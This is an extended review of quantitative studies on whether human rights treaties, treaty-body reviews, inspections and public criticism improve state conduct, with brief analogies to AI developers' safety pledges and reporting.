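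Hathaway concluded that no treaty she studied was reliably associated with better practice. She thought it premature to rule out that treaties cause abuse, but did not claim to have proved it. She suggested that ratifying relieves pressure for reform, but acknowledged that a selection effect could also explain her figures, with abusive governments more eager to ratify. To separate these explanations, she needed a factor that made a country more likely to ratify but was otherwise unrelated to how much it tortured, and she couldn't find one.

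### The exchange with Goodman and Jinks

The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks published a critique in 2003, *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*. One of their objections was that if a government becomes more open after ratifying, outsiders will learn of more abuse and the country's score will get worse, even if the police are beating fewer people.

They also objected to treating ratification as the moment a treaty starts to work. A government may change its laws and retrain its police in the years before it ratifies. Hathaway's method would count those improvements as part of the country's record without the treaty, which makes the treaty look useless. And they doubted that ratification relieves pressure, since critics can hold a government to a rule it has publicly accepted.

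Hathaway replied in the same journal with *Testing Conventional Wisdom*, which defended checking lawyers' assumptions against data. Her original article had already answered the objection that better information explained her results. She had found similar patterns in several unrelated sources, and while scoring the State Department reports she had noticed that their criticism seemed milder for countries that had just ratified. If better information were the cause, nearly every treaty should also have looked harmful, but the bad results were concentrated among the treaties on torture and genocide and the regional treaties.

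The last argument is weaker than it looks because it doesn't apply to every measure. Better access to prisons would change torture scores a great deal, since torture happens in secret, but anyone can count the women in a parliament. Hathaway's use of years since ratification accounts for treaties that work slowly, but not for reforms made before ratification, so that objection still holds.

### Empty promises and outside pressure

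Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, asked whether treaties could help indirectly even if they failed directly. They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999, measuring government repression on a scale that covered murder, torture, disappearances and detention without charge. Their controls included the previous year's repression, income, trade, democracy and population, and they also checked for the effects of war.

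Guatemala, one of their examples, ratified its first major UN human rights treaty in 1982, while the government was reportedly carrying out political murders. It had joined all six major treaties by 1992, but violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's statistical analysis, ratification did not improve governments' conduct and was sometimes associated with more repression. But countries whose citizens and groups belonged to more international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had less repression. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that treaties had made human rights a standard that no government could easily dismiss, and that campaigners used this standard against governments whether or not those governments had ratified. They called this a "paradox of empty promises".

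The link with NGOs could also arise because governments that are becoming less repressive let more of their citizens join international groups. Controlling for democracy and past repression would only partly deal with this. The larger claim that treaties gave campaigners their standard may well be true, but comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers can't test it, because the standard applies to both.

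Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also considered two explanations for a "negative effect." A government might use its membership to deflect criticism while it increased repression, in which case the treaty did harm. Or repression might have been rising anyway, in which case the treaty had no effect, even though the figures would be the same.

### The most repressive states

Supporters of treaties could still say these studies tested for improvement too early or assumed the wrong pattern of change. Some looked for improvement in the year of ratification, and others assumed it would build up steadily. A dictatorship might need years to retrain its police and then change abruptly.

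In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) looked for delayed effects of this kind in data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003, focusing on the civil rights covenant and the torture convention. They scored repression from 1 to 5, relying mainly on Amnesty International's reports, and classed a state as repressive if it scored 3 or worse when it ratified. At level 3, political imprisonment is extensive and political murders may be common.

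Repressive states were just as likely to join human rights treaties as other states. Joining had no clear effect on most of the very repressive states, either immediately or many years later. Democracy and civil society did not explain how the worst abusers behaved after joining, and accepting more oversight from the treaty bodies did not make reform much more likely.

This is stronger evidence against treaties than the earlier average results because it concerns the governments the treaties were mainly written to restrain and allows time for them to take effect. It doesn't show that treaties are useless in countries with milder abuse, or in a repressive country once its government has begun to lose control.

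### Where treaties seem to help

Neumayer (2005) found that the effect of ratification usually varied by country. Ratification was more likely to be associated with improvements in human rights the more democratic a country was, or the more its citizens took part in international NGOs. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, it made no difference or was sometimes associated with more violations.

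Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She found that ratified treaties had improved rights on average in many parts of the world, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

Simmons argues that citizens need both a motive and the means to enforce a treaty. People in stable democracies lack the motive, and those in stable dictatorships lack the means.

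To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the time and risk of a campaign are a burden of 2 to its organisers. In a stable democracy, the missing rights are worth only 2 to them, so even with an 80 percent chance of success the campaign is worth 1.6 and they don't organise. In a dictatorship, the rights are worth 20 but the chance of success is 2 percent, so the campaign is worth 0.4 and they don't organise either. In a country between the two, the rights might be worth 10 and the chance of success might be 40 percent, so the campaign is worth 4 and people organise.

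Simmons tested this on a range of outcomes beyond torture and political murder, including the death penalty, freedom of religion, the ratio of girls to boys in primary school, access to modern contraception and other reproductive health care, child labour and child immunisation. She also studied campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel, and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia, to see whether people used the treaties. She calls the evidence taken together "pretty compelling" but says no single indicator or story settles the matter.

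Other researchers have found some support for the steps between ratification and better treatment of people. Simmons cites work by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink, who found that countries with specific treaty commitments had many more human rights cases in their own courts. Earlier work by Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim linked such cases to better treatment. Other factors could explain each link, but a treaty that nobody used at home would be unlikely to produce both.

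Simmons and Neumayer disagree about established democracies. Neumayer's view that treaties help more the more democratic a country is implies that these countries should improve most, whereas Simmons expects little change in them. Hathaway found gains among full democracies, but they mostly vanished when she added countries with democracy scores of 6 to 9. This counts against Simmons's view but doesn't settle the disagreement. A country can stay at 7 for decades, so its score is a poor guide to whether it is in transition.

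### How much a regression can establish

These studies all used regressions, which estimate how two things move together while holding other measured factors constant. A regression can show that ratifiers behaved differently from what their income, wars and politics would predict. But it can't show that the treaty caused the difference unless it accounts for every other important influence.

A president facing growing protests might ratify the torture convention to calm them and also tell the police to beat the organisers. If the protests fall short of a civil war, the controls won't account for them, and the treaty will appear to have increased torture. A reforming president who ratifies and sacks the worst police chiefs in the same month would make the treaty look effective. Giving each country its own baseline doesn't help in either case, because other influences on torture changed at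 the same time as ratification.

A finding of no difference is also hard to interpret. Treaties might help in some countries and do harm in others, leaving an average effect near zero. Hathaway also suggested that treaties might improve conduct everywhere by changing what people expect of any government. Non-ratifiers would then improve too, and comparing the two groups would miss the benefit.

The comparison also gets harder as more states join a treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated that by 2003 a typical state, repressive or not, was almost certain to have joined at least one of the two treaties they studied. The few states that had not joined were probably a poor guide to how members would have behaved without the treaties. AI pledges present the same problem, with far fewer cases to compare, because nearly all the leading American developers signed the Seoul commitments.

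Despite their opposite main conclusions, these researchers agree on a good deal. None of them found that ratification alone reforms a secure dictatorship. Hathaway, Neumayer and Simmons all found better results where people had at least some way to hold a government to its commitments, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found less repression where citizens had links to outside campaigners.

The studies disagree most about the effect of ratification in the remaining countries. If ratification by a dictatorship does nothing, campaigners lose little by encouraging it, and may gain if the regime later weakens. If it relieves pressure for reform, as Hathaway suspected, ratifying without complying harms people. Researchers can't confidently tell from the regressions which is true.

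The studies' agreement is also weaker evidence because most of their scores for torture and political violence come from the same annual reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. If the reports' writers became stricter over the years as more countries ratified, all of these studies would share the same error.

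## Re-analyses that correct for who ratifies and how abuse is recorded

The early comparisons had two problems. They couldn't control for unmeasured differences between countries that ratify and countries that don't, such as how much their leaders care about human rights, and monitors may have become stricter over the years. Since 2005, researchers have tried to correct for both. Their corrections removed some of the apparent harm from treaties and some of the apparent benefit.

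### Treaties that screen and treaties that constrain

Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise to let people exchange money freely to pay foreigners for imports and similar transactions. In 2000 Simmons found that, after controlling for economic conditions, countries that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments than countries that had not.

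Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and argued that much of the difference between signatories and other countries existed before they signed. The IMF usually presses a member to lift its restrictions before urging it to accept Article VIII. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 percent to 31 percent, and from then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed. If countries are urged to sign only after they have changed their behaviour, their compliance afterwards is not evidence that signing caused the change.

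Simmons had controlled for factors such as growth and the balance of payments, but not for influences that nobody has measured, such as how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets. To account for these, von Stein estimated three equations together: one for which countries sign, one for which signatories restrict payments, and one for which non-signatories do. She then tested whether the parts of these decisions that the measured factors can't explain were correlated. If countries that sign unexpectedly are also unexpectedly open, something unmeasured probably influenced both.

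Among signatories, the unmeasured traits that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments, with a strong correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among non-signatories the correlation was −0.34, which chance could explain. Once von Stein accounted for these correlations, signing cut the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Without the correction, the estimated cut in the second year was 23 points.

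She concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening out uncommitted governments, which would avoid the effort of preparing to sign. Markets can therefore trust a signatory even if the promise itself changes little afterwards.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same journal issue with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that countries don't sign at random, since nobody could infer anything from a signature if they did. But they argued that a treaty can attract sincere governments and also constrain them years later, when a crisis tempts them to break it. They also interpreted the early improvement differently. A government that plans to sign may lift its restrictions first because it expects consequences for breaking the promise later, and in that case the treaty has changed its conduct before it signs.

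Von Stein had considered that possibility and thought it unlikely. Restrictions were least common in the year of signing and became more common afterwards, which would be odd if governments were worried about their reputations. Countries that eventually signed also restricted payments less than countries that never signed, even many years before signing.

The statistical part of the reply is more damaging. Von Stein had changed several things about Simmons's model at once, including how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins kept all her other changes but assumed no unmeasured selection, and estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13.7 percentage points in the first year. When they reran her model with selection included, the estimate was 9.8 points. Unmeasured selection therefore accounted for only about 4 points, and most of the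 fall from Simmons's original estimate came from von Stein's other changes. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes this type of model unreliable.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each country that signed with one that looked the same beforehand but didn't sign. They divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these a country signed in the fifth year, and another 1,634 were possible comparisons. Most of the comparisons were of little use because, judging by their circumstances, the countries in them had a 2 percent chance of signing on average, against 43 percent for the actual signatories. Simmons and Hopkins found close matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, and the countries in each pair had the same number of years of restrictions before the signing. They also checked that the two groups were equally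 open to foreign capital and equally likely to belong to the world trade system, as a rough measure of political will.

In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matched partners. The margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be small. Matching also accounts only for what researchers have measured, and two countries with the same record and openness to capital may still have very different finance ministers. The exchange makes it likely that Article VIII had some effect of its own, but it doesn't establish how much.

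No body like the IMF holds states back from joining human rights treaties until they are ready. Any government can join the torture convention while its police are still torturing people, and Hollyer and Rosendorff found that autocracies with the worst torture were somewhat more likely to join. Selection could therefore bias the results in the opposite direction. Von Stein's mathematics applies here too. If the unmeasured traits that lead states to sign also make them behave worse, a simple comparison will understate the treaty's effect, and correcting for selection might reveal a benefit.

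### Matched countries and three treaties

In 2010, the political scientist Daniel Hill used matching to compare countries that had ratified a treaty with otherwise similar countries that had not. He studied the torture convention, the civil rights covenant, and the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (the women's convention). His measures came from a project led by David Cingranelli and David Richards, which turns annual human rights reports into scores. Torture is scored from 0 (frequent) to 2 (none). Adding similar scores for political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment gives a scale of physical abuse from 0 to 8. Women's political, economic and social rights are each scored from 0 to 3.

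Hill found that countries that ratified the torture convention or the civil rights covenant did worse afterwards than similar countries that had not ratified it, while those that ratified the women's convention did better.

His matching could not account for a government's private attitude to treaties, the kind of factor that worried von Stein. In 2013 Yonatan Lupu estimated that attitude from the treaties each government had joined or stayed out of, using a technique political scientists often use to infer American legislators' positions from their votes. He then matched countries with similar attitudes. He found that the women's convention still improved women's rights, but he found no clear effect in either direction for the torture convention or the covenant's protections against physical abuse.

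So the harm that Hill found may have come from differences between the governments that joined and those that didn't. But Lupu's method can only capture a general willingness to join treaties, and a president's support for treaties on trade and the environment may not indicate how they plan to treat political prisoners.

In another 2013 article, Lupu found that the civil rights covenant did improve freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion. He attributed the difference to how easily violations can be proved in court. A judge can easily establish that the government closed a newspaper, but the main witnesses to torture are usually the victim and the torturers. Assessing the covenant only as a whole would therefore hide an improvement in some of its rights.

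*Do Human Rights Treaties Work?* re-analyzes Hill's study and reaches a less encouraging conclusion. It starts from a diagram of possible causes, then estimates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn each result. The three treaties mostly had no detectable effect on the rights they cover. Where the analysis did find an effect, an unmeasured influence could easily have produced it. This weakens the evidence for both the apparent harm on torture and the apparent benefit for women.

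### How better monitoring can hide an improvement

All the studies that rely on annual reports assume a given score means the same thing every year. In an invented example, police in one country torture 100 people in the year before it ratifies a treaty. Monitors discover 40 percent of the cases, so they record 40. Ten years later police torture 80 people, but campaigners now have offices in the provincial towns and monitors discover 60 percent of the cases, so they record 48.

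Torture has fallen by a fifth, but recorded cases have risen by a fifth to 48, all of them real. In this example, the country would look worse after ratifying if monitors then discovered more than 50 percent of cases.

In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. He called this the changing standard of accountability. A beating that monitors would have passed over in 1980 as ordinary police roughness might count as torture in 2005. Anyone who grades AI developers year after year faces the same difficulty in comparing results over time.

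If monitoring standards rose equally for every country, the change would cancel out when researchers compared countries in the same year, but it would distort comparisons between earlier and later years. Countries almost never leave human rights treaties, so a country's years as a member come after its years outside. The extra abuse recorded under stricter monitoring will then look like a consequence of ratification.

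Fariss tried to separate conduct from the standard used to judge it with a latent variable model, which uses several imperfect signs to estimate something that nobody can observe directly. Exam boards use similar models to infer a student's ability from answers to many questions, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

Fariss's model has thirteen "questions", each a different record of how a government treated people. Eight are scores, including Hathaway's for torture, that researchers derived mostly from annual reports. The other five record events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Scholars keep correcting those five as new evidence turns up, so Fariss assumed they meant the same thing in every year.

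For the eight scores from reports, he let the difficulty change from year to year. Suppose two governments, twenty years apart, have identical records on mass killing and executions, but the later one gets worse marks in the annual reports. If this happens across many countries, the model estimates that the reports have become stricter and adjusts the later marks upwards. It then gives each country a yearly score, from about −3 for the most repressive to about 3 for the least, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

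Human rights had improved a good deal since the late 1970s on Fariss's scores, but barely at all on the older measures. His scores also changed the result for the torture convention, showing better records for ratifiers than for non-ratifiers. In 2018 he extended the analysis to the six major human rights treaties and generally found the same positive relationship.

### Does the correction go too far?

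In 2018, Cingranelli, whose project supplied four of the thirteen measures, and Mikhail Filippov argued that the rare events had far too much influence on the scores. They replaced the real data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, reran the model, and got the same improving trend. When they changed the model so that all the measures could influence the scores to a similar degree, the improvement disappeared.

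Fariss replied in 2019 that his critics had misunderstood where the standard changes. He argued that it changes in the monitors' reports, even though academics may apply the same coding rules to those reports every year, because a longer report with more witnesses will produce a worse score under any fixed rule. He also argued that mass killing and torture belong on one scale of repression, and used simulations to defend his conclusion that governments' conduct had improved.

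Fariss is convincing about the reports, since a monitor in 1980 very likely knew less about a distant prison than one in 2010. But the test with random numbers casts serious doubt on using his scores to judge the torture convention. Governments may well have committed fewer massacres while their police beat suspects as much as before, and we can't tell from data on massacres whether that happened. His work shows that the older scores probably made treaties look worse than they were, but it is much weaker evidence that the torture convention reduced torture.

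### Improvement that began before ratification

Changing the scores creates a new problem. If human rights have been improving nearly everywhere, a country will tend to behave better in later years, when it is also more likely to belong to a treaty. Membership will then correlate with better conduct even if it has no effect.

Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argued that the newer, more hopeful studies had not dealt with this. On Fariss's scores, the worldwide improvement seems to have begun in the 1970s, before the torture convention existed. They plotted countries' scores for the ten years before and after ratification and found that conduct was often improving already and did not visibly improve faster afterward. Countries also tended to keep their places in the ranking. Differences in how repressive governments were in 1980 accounted for 56 percent of the variation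 in 2000.

They then tested seven combinations of treaty and outcome. Without controls, ratification was associated with better conduct in five of the seven. That number fell to four with controls for democracy, income and population. On the Cingranelli and Richards scores for torture and physical abuse, ratifiers of the torture convention and the civil rights covenant looked worse, much as they had in the earliest studies.

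Chilton and Posner then tested all seven with five models that allow for trends in different ways, for instance by comparing each country with its own past or by giving each country its own rate of improvement. Only five of the 35 results showed a benefit. They set a loose standard for what counted as a result, so chance alone would produce one or two such results.

They checked those five results by randomly shuffling the real ratification dates among countries a thousand times and rerunning the analysis each time. A fake ratification can't protect anybody, yet in four of the five cases the result from the real dates did not stand out from the results from the fake ones. The exception was one of the two favourable results for women's political rights, which stood out by a fairly small margin.

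This table shows the results of each approach for the three treaties. The last column is the number of models, out of the five that allow for trends, in which conduct was better after ratification.

| Treaty and conduct | Hill | Lupu | Chilton and Posner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture convention: torture | Worse | No clear effect | 0 of 5 with scores from annual reports; 2 of 5 with Fariss's scores |
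| Civil rights covenant: physical abuse | Worse | No clear effect | 0 of 5 with either set of scores |
| Women's convention: women's rights | Better | Better | Political rights 2 of 5; social rights 1 of 5; economic rights 0 of 5 |

Models that allow for trends can also miss real effects. One of the five tests only for a change straight after ratification, which is too soon for a government to retrain its police. Another assumes each country would have kept improving at a steady rate, so if a treaty worked gradually over twenty years, the model could count much of its effect as part of the country's own trend. Chilton and Posner said they were illustrating a problem with a simplified version of the research, and that more complex models might produce different results. They did not test whether treaties work better in some kinds of country than in others.

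It is harder to answer their argument that Fariss's scores, which measure violence by governments, also improve with ratification of treaties on women's rights and on economic and social rights. Those treaties have little to do with how police treat detainees. If they appear to reduce torture about as much as the torture convention does, the most likely explanation is that something else was improving at the same time.

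### Which treaties, and in which countries

Re-analyses have weakened the claim that joining a treaty makes a government more abusive. For the torture convention, the finding depends on treating old and new reports as equivalent, and it disappears when researchers match countries on their attitude to treaties. That leaves little for Hathaway's idea that ratifying relieves pressure for reform to explain, although these studies don't rule out that this happens in some countries.

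The opposite claim, that the torture convention reduces torture, is not much better supported. On present evidence, its average effect is probably small and might be zero. The same is true of the civil rights covenant's effect on physical abuse, though its results are better for freedoms that people exercise in public. The women's convention has the best record of the three, mainly on political rights.

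The re-analyses mostly change the estimate of how effective a treaty is. They do not show that ratifiers keep their promises, and what happens in prisons still falls far short of what the treaty requires.

Results for particular kinds of country are more mixed than the earlier studies suggested. Neumayer expected treaties to help most in strong democracies, and Simmons in countries partway to democracy. *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties* (Hill and Watson) tests both ideas on the women's convention, using a new measure of women's rights and models that let the treaty's effect vary between countries. The effect did not depend on how democratic a country was, so neither idea held up.

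For other treaties, a country's institutions do seem to matter. Chilton and Posner's review cites a 2015 study by Lupu, which found that ratifying the civil rights covenant was associated with better conduct where more groups in the legislature could block the government. Von Stein found in 2016 that democracies that had ratified a convention on the minimum working age had less of the child labour it prohibits. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), the sociologist Wade Cole examined state capacity as an explanation for poor compliance with the covenant and found that ratifiers with capable bureaucracies protected rights better. That fits the managerial school's view that some governments break promises because they can't carry them out.

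These findings need some caution because researchers can divide countries by democracy, courts, legislatures or bureaucracy, and can choose among many treaties and measures, so some combinations will show an effect by chance. Chilton and Posner raise this problem about the whole second wave of research. Findings that several methods support deserve the most confidence, which favours the women's convention over the other treaties. If its effect is unrelated to democracy, the convention may help even under dictatorships, perhaps because a dictator can let more women into parliament without weakening his hold on power.

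## Studies of reporting, inspection and public criticism

Members of the same treaty can face very different amounts of scrutiny. By 2014, 53 members of the torture convention had completed three or more reviews by its committee, while others had never submitted a report. If promises work because someone checks them, the members with the most reviews should have improved more than the rest.

### Late reports and candid ones

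The torture convention requires a government to report within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2015) found that in June 2011, 30 of the 147 members had never reported, with Somalia twenty years late, and 122 had at least one periodic report overdue. The record had improved by the end of 2017, when 25 of 162 members still owed a first report and another 37 owed a later one, according to *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019). Both counts include reports for which the committee had agreed to a later date.

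Countries with frequent torture were about as likely to report as countries with none on record, and wealth made no clear difference. Governments reported more often when their neighbours did, and when they had a national human rights institution, a public body that watches over rights. New democracies were less likely to report than stable regimes, whether democratic or not.

Creamer and Simmons scored every report from 0 to 6 to measure how seriously governments took reporting. A report could earn up to two points for admitting gaps in the law, up to three for admitting problems in practice, such as bad prison conditions, and one for including relevant statistics. A government's later reports could earn up to three more points for responding to the committee's earlier concerns. To get the top marks, governments had to include plans to fix the problems as well as admit them.

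A government would score 3, close to the average of 3.3, if its report discussed at length its failure to define torture in law, described its prisons only in positive terms, and gave figures on prosecutions. The score measures candour, so a government that tortures and admits it can score higher than one that has few abuses to report. Nobody checked whether the reports were accurate.

Democracies wrote more candid reports, and new democracies wrote especially candid ones when they reported at all. A country's torture record did not predict the quality of its reports. A scorecard for AI developers would likewise have to rate how much a company discloses separately from how safely it behaves.

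### Conduct after repeated reviews

In the 2019 study, Creamer and Simmons followed 154 members of the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. They used Fariss's scores, which adjust for monitors becoming stricter over time, to measure conduct two years after each review.

The effect of repeated reviews is hard to estimate with an ordinary regression. A government's past conduct may affect whether it takes part in the next review, so researchers need to control for it. But past conduct may also result partly from earlier reviews, in which case controlling for it would remove some of the effect they are trying to measure.

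Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by weighting the governments. They estimated how likely each government was to undergo a review in a given year, based on its wealth, institutions, treaty commitments, past conduct and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to governments that underwent a review when it was unlikely, or didn't when it was likely. Suppose that of ten similar governments, eight undergo a review and two don't. Each of the two counts as five governments and each of the eight as one and a quarter, so each group represents all ten.

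A single review raised a country's score by only an estimated 0.15 points, on a scale from about −3 to 3, and in some versions of the analysis chance could explain the result. The estimate for an additional review, accounting for a country's history of reviews, was clearer, at about 0.235 points. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 points between 2004 and 2005, after the Orange Revolution brought an opposition candidate to power.

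Creamer and Simmons call the improvement modest, but it seems large for a discussion with a committee of ten experts. If the effect adds up from one review to the next, three extra reviews would raise a country's score by about 0.7 points. Argentina's score rose by only 0.63 between 2004 and 2013, even though a new president purged the leadership of the army and police during that period.

Some of the estimate therefore probably reflects other differences between countries that keep returning for review and those that don't. A country's total number of reviews can only rise, and Fariss's scores have risen in much of the world, so the two could be correlated even if reviews had no effect. Chilton and Posner found the same problem in studies of ratification. The analysis allows for a common trend, but reviews could still look effective in a country that was already improving unusually fast.

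Creamer and Simmons also calculated that their result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual level if unmeasured differences made reviewed governments about 0.1 points better. They think such differences are unlikely to affect the finding much. But the margin is not very comfortable, because 0.1 points is only about half of Ukraine's gain in that one year.

### How a review reaches a parliament

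The committee can't compel a government to do anything, so if reviews reduce torture, people in the country are probably using them. Creamer and Simmons looked for evidence of this among local campaigners, newspapers and legislators.

Between 2007 and 2014 the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each government report, and in all but two of those years local groups wrote more of them than international groups did. When Ecuador's government reported in 2009, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence gave an account of ill-treatment in detention that didn't match the government's, and the committee repeated the discrepancies in its conclusions. Groups wrote hardly any shadow reports where torture was minimal. Local groups were also reluctant to write them about governments that tortured systematically, so the committee had less local help with the worst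 cases.

Creamer and Simmons then searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries. Coverage of the committee rose sharply in the year of a country's review and stayed somewhat higher the year after. Venezuela's newspapers had published almost nothing about the committee until the country's 2014 review, which led to twenty-five articles.

Legislators also used the committee's recommendations, though slowly. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet sent Congress a bill within months, but it never left the lower house. Ten deputies introduced another in 2014, citing the recommendations. It became law in 2016, after senators removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties and statutes of limitations for torture. In Mexico, legislators cited the committee's 2012 criticisms during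 a long reform effort that ended with a new torture law in 2017.

This evidence makes the domestic route plausible, but Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because it had active campaigners and a fairly free press, so the route may not exist elsewhere. They don't claim that the committee caused the new laws, and a better law may not change what happens in a police station. Another of their articles, *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019), adds three routes: officials absorb the treaty's norms, governments learn how to carry them out, and the committees develop the law itself.

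An AI developer's report on its own models could work similarly if employees, journalists and legislators read it and outsiders know enough to contradict it. The torture research gives little reason to expect a single report to have much effect if nobody responds to it.

### Prison visits and rulings on complaints

Inspectors can learn things that a government leaves out of its reports. The Optional Protocol to the torture convention, in force since 2006, requires member states to admit the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture to places of detention and to set up their own inspection bodies. The subcommittee keeps its findings confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. Confidentiality may help inspectors get cooperation, but it makes their influence hard to study.

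In Argentina, for example, the torture committee recommended a national body with the power to inspect prisons in 2004, but Congress had still not acted when the subcommittee visited in 2012. Creamer and Simmons found that the visit directly prompted a bill. One senator urged colleagues to hurry because the UN's representatives would be coming back, and Congress approved the new body that November. The visit seems to have achieved what the written recommendation had not, though Creamer and Simmons did not measure whether prisoners were treated better afterwards.

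*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, provides the broadest evidence on inspection, covering domestic and international monitors in sixteen countries over thirty years. Detention safeguards that police applied in practice, such as prompt access to a lawyer, had the strongest link to less torture. Independent monitoring was also linked to less torture, but complaints bodies had no measurable effect. Governments that let inspectors into their prisons may also be more willing to stop torture, so inspection may account for only part of the difference.

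According to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, governments comply with only 19 to 39 percent of treaty bodies' rulings on individual complaints, depending partly on whether researchers count partial compliance. The compliance rate is 50 to 60 percent for human rights judgments in the European system and 14 percent for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

The Inter-American Court's judgments are legally binding, while the treaty bodies' rulings generally are not, so legal force alone doesn't explain the ranking. The court often orders governments to investigate and prosecute officials, which is much harder than paying compensation, so the depth of its demands probably explains some of its low compliance rate. OpenGlobalRights reports that failures to comply with treaty bodies' rulings often come from managerial hurdles, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

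### Criticism from outside

Public criticism doesn't need a government's consent. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied what happened after Amnesty International, Western news media and the UN Commission on Human Rights criticised governments for abuses. The data covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000.

After being criticised, governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, which sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggested two reasons. A president can call an election fairly easily but may not control the police in a distant province. Some governments may also use violence to offset the reform, for example by holding the election their critics demanded and then terrorising the opposition's supporters.

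It is hard to tell from these figures how much harm criticism does. Campaigners pay most attention to countries where violence is already getting worse, so violence may keep rising after they publish for reasons unrelated to their criticism. The mixed results are still informative, because this tendency alone would not explain why political rights improved at the same time.

Amanda Murdie and David Davis found more encouraging results in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), which used data on criticism by more than 400 human rights organisations. Governments' human rights practices improved after criticism when these organisations were also present in the country, or when other governments and groups added pressure. This fits the Latin American evidence, in which local groups supplied facts and legislators took up the committee's recommendations. But a government that tolerates human rights organisations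 may be easier to influence anyway, and the worst governments often drive them out.

If companies respond as the governments Hafner-Burton studied did, criticism will mostly change the practices that outsiders can see. An AI developer criticized for releasing a model without a safety report could publish one within weeks while postponing expensive security work that outsiders cannot check. Critics who checked only for the report would record an improvement.

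### Treaties in other fields

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on many kinds of treaties, which Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically.

Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the review covered treaties among more than two countries and converted results to Z-statistics, a common scale for how clearly a result differs from chance. The researchers had already published a plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that included comparisons by policy field and strength of enforcement, so they are less likely to have chosen those comparisons to fit the results. Poirier told the science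 magazine Nautilus that 82 of the studies had enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

Of six policy fields, only trade and finance showed consistent evidence that treaties achieved their aims. The other five were human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security, and Hoffman warns that some treaties in these fields may have done harm.

Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports no evidence that provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made treaties more effective. Treaties with enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, did better.

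This result for oversight and Creamer and Simmons's can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hoffman's team compared treaties that had oversight with treaties that didn't, while Creamer and Simmons compared countries within one treaty, some of which had gone through many reviews and some none. A treaty can have an oversight committee even though dozens of its members fail to report to it, so oversight could appear ineffective when treaties are compared and still help the countries that take part.

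Pooling studies also can't correct errors that many of them share. Many early researchers on human rights treaties may have mistaken stricter monitoring for worse conduct, and combining their results would make that mistake look more certain. The finding for human rights is therefore good evidence that researchers have not reliably detected a benefit, but weaker evidence that there is none.

The finding on enforcement also needs some caution. The UN committees can't impose fines or expel members, so evidence about sanctions comes mainly from other kinds of treaties. Governments also have less reason to retaliate over human rights than over trade, so a sanctions clause in a human rights treaty might go unused, as the clauses on complaints between states did for decades.

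Hoffman also reports that studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and studies of treaties entering into force found none. The team concluded that effective treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than through their later legal force. This is hard to reconcile with the result on enforcement, since nobody can normally impose a treaty's sanctions before it is in force. Governments may change their conduct early because they expect sanctions, or those that agree to treaties with sanctions may have been willing to change anyway.

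### Who accepts the stronger checks

If only well-behaved governments accept strong provisions, those provisions will look effective even if they change nothing. The evidence for this objection is strongest for optional checks. Among the democracies Hathaway studied, those with the worst torture almost never let other states file complaints against them. Creamer and Simmons found in 2015 that governments that let individuals file complaints were also more likely to submit their reports. Those reports were more candid on average, but the difference disappeared after controlling for other factors.

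Treaty bodies can rule on complaints only against governments that have agreed to accept them, and those governments carry out at most about two fifths of the rulings. They may need the procedure less than other governments do, but they still have a good deal to correct, and the procedure often fails to get a remedy from them.

The objection is weaker for compulsory reporting. Heavy torturers were not noticeably less likely to report, and members that had never reported by 2014 started with better scores on Fariss's scale than those that had. The members that went through reviews later overtook them. If reviews simply attracted governments with good records, the members that reported would be expected to start with better scores.

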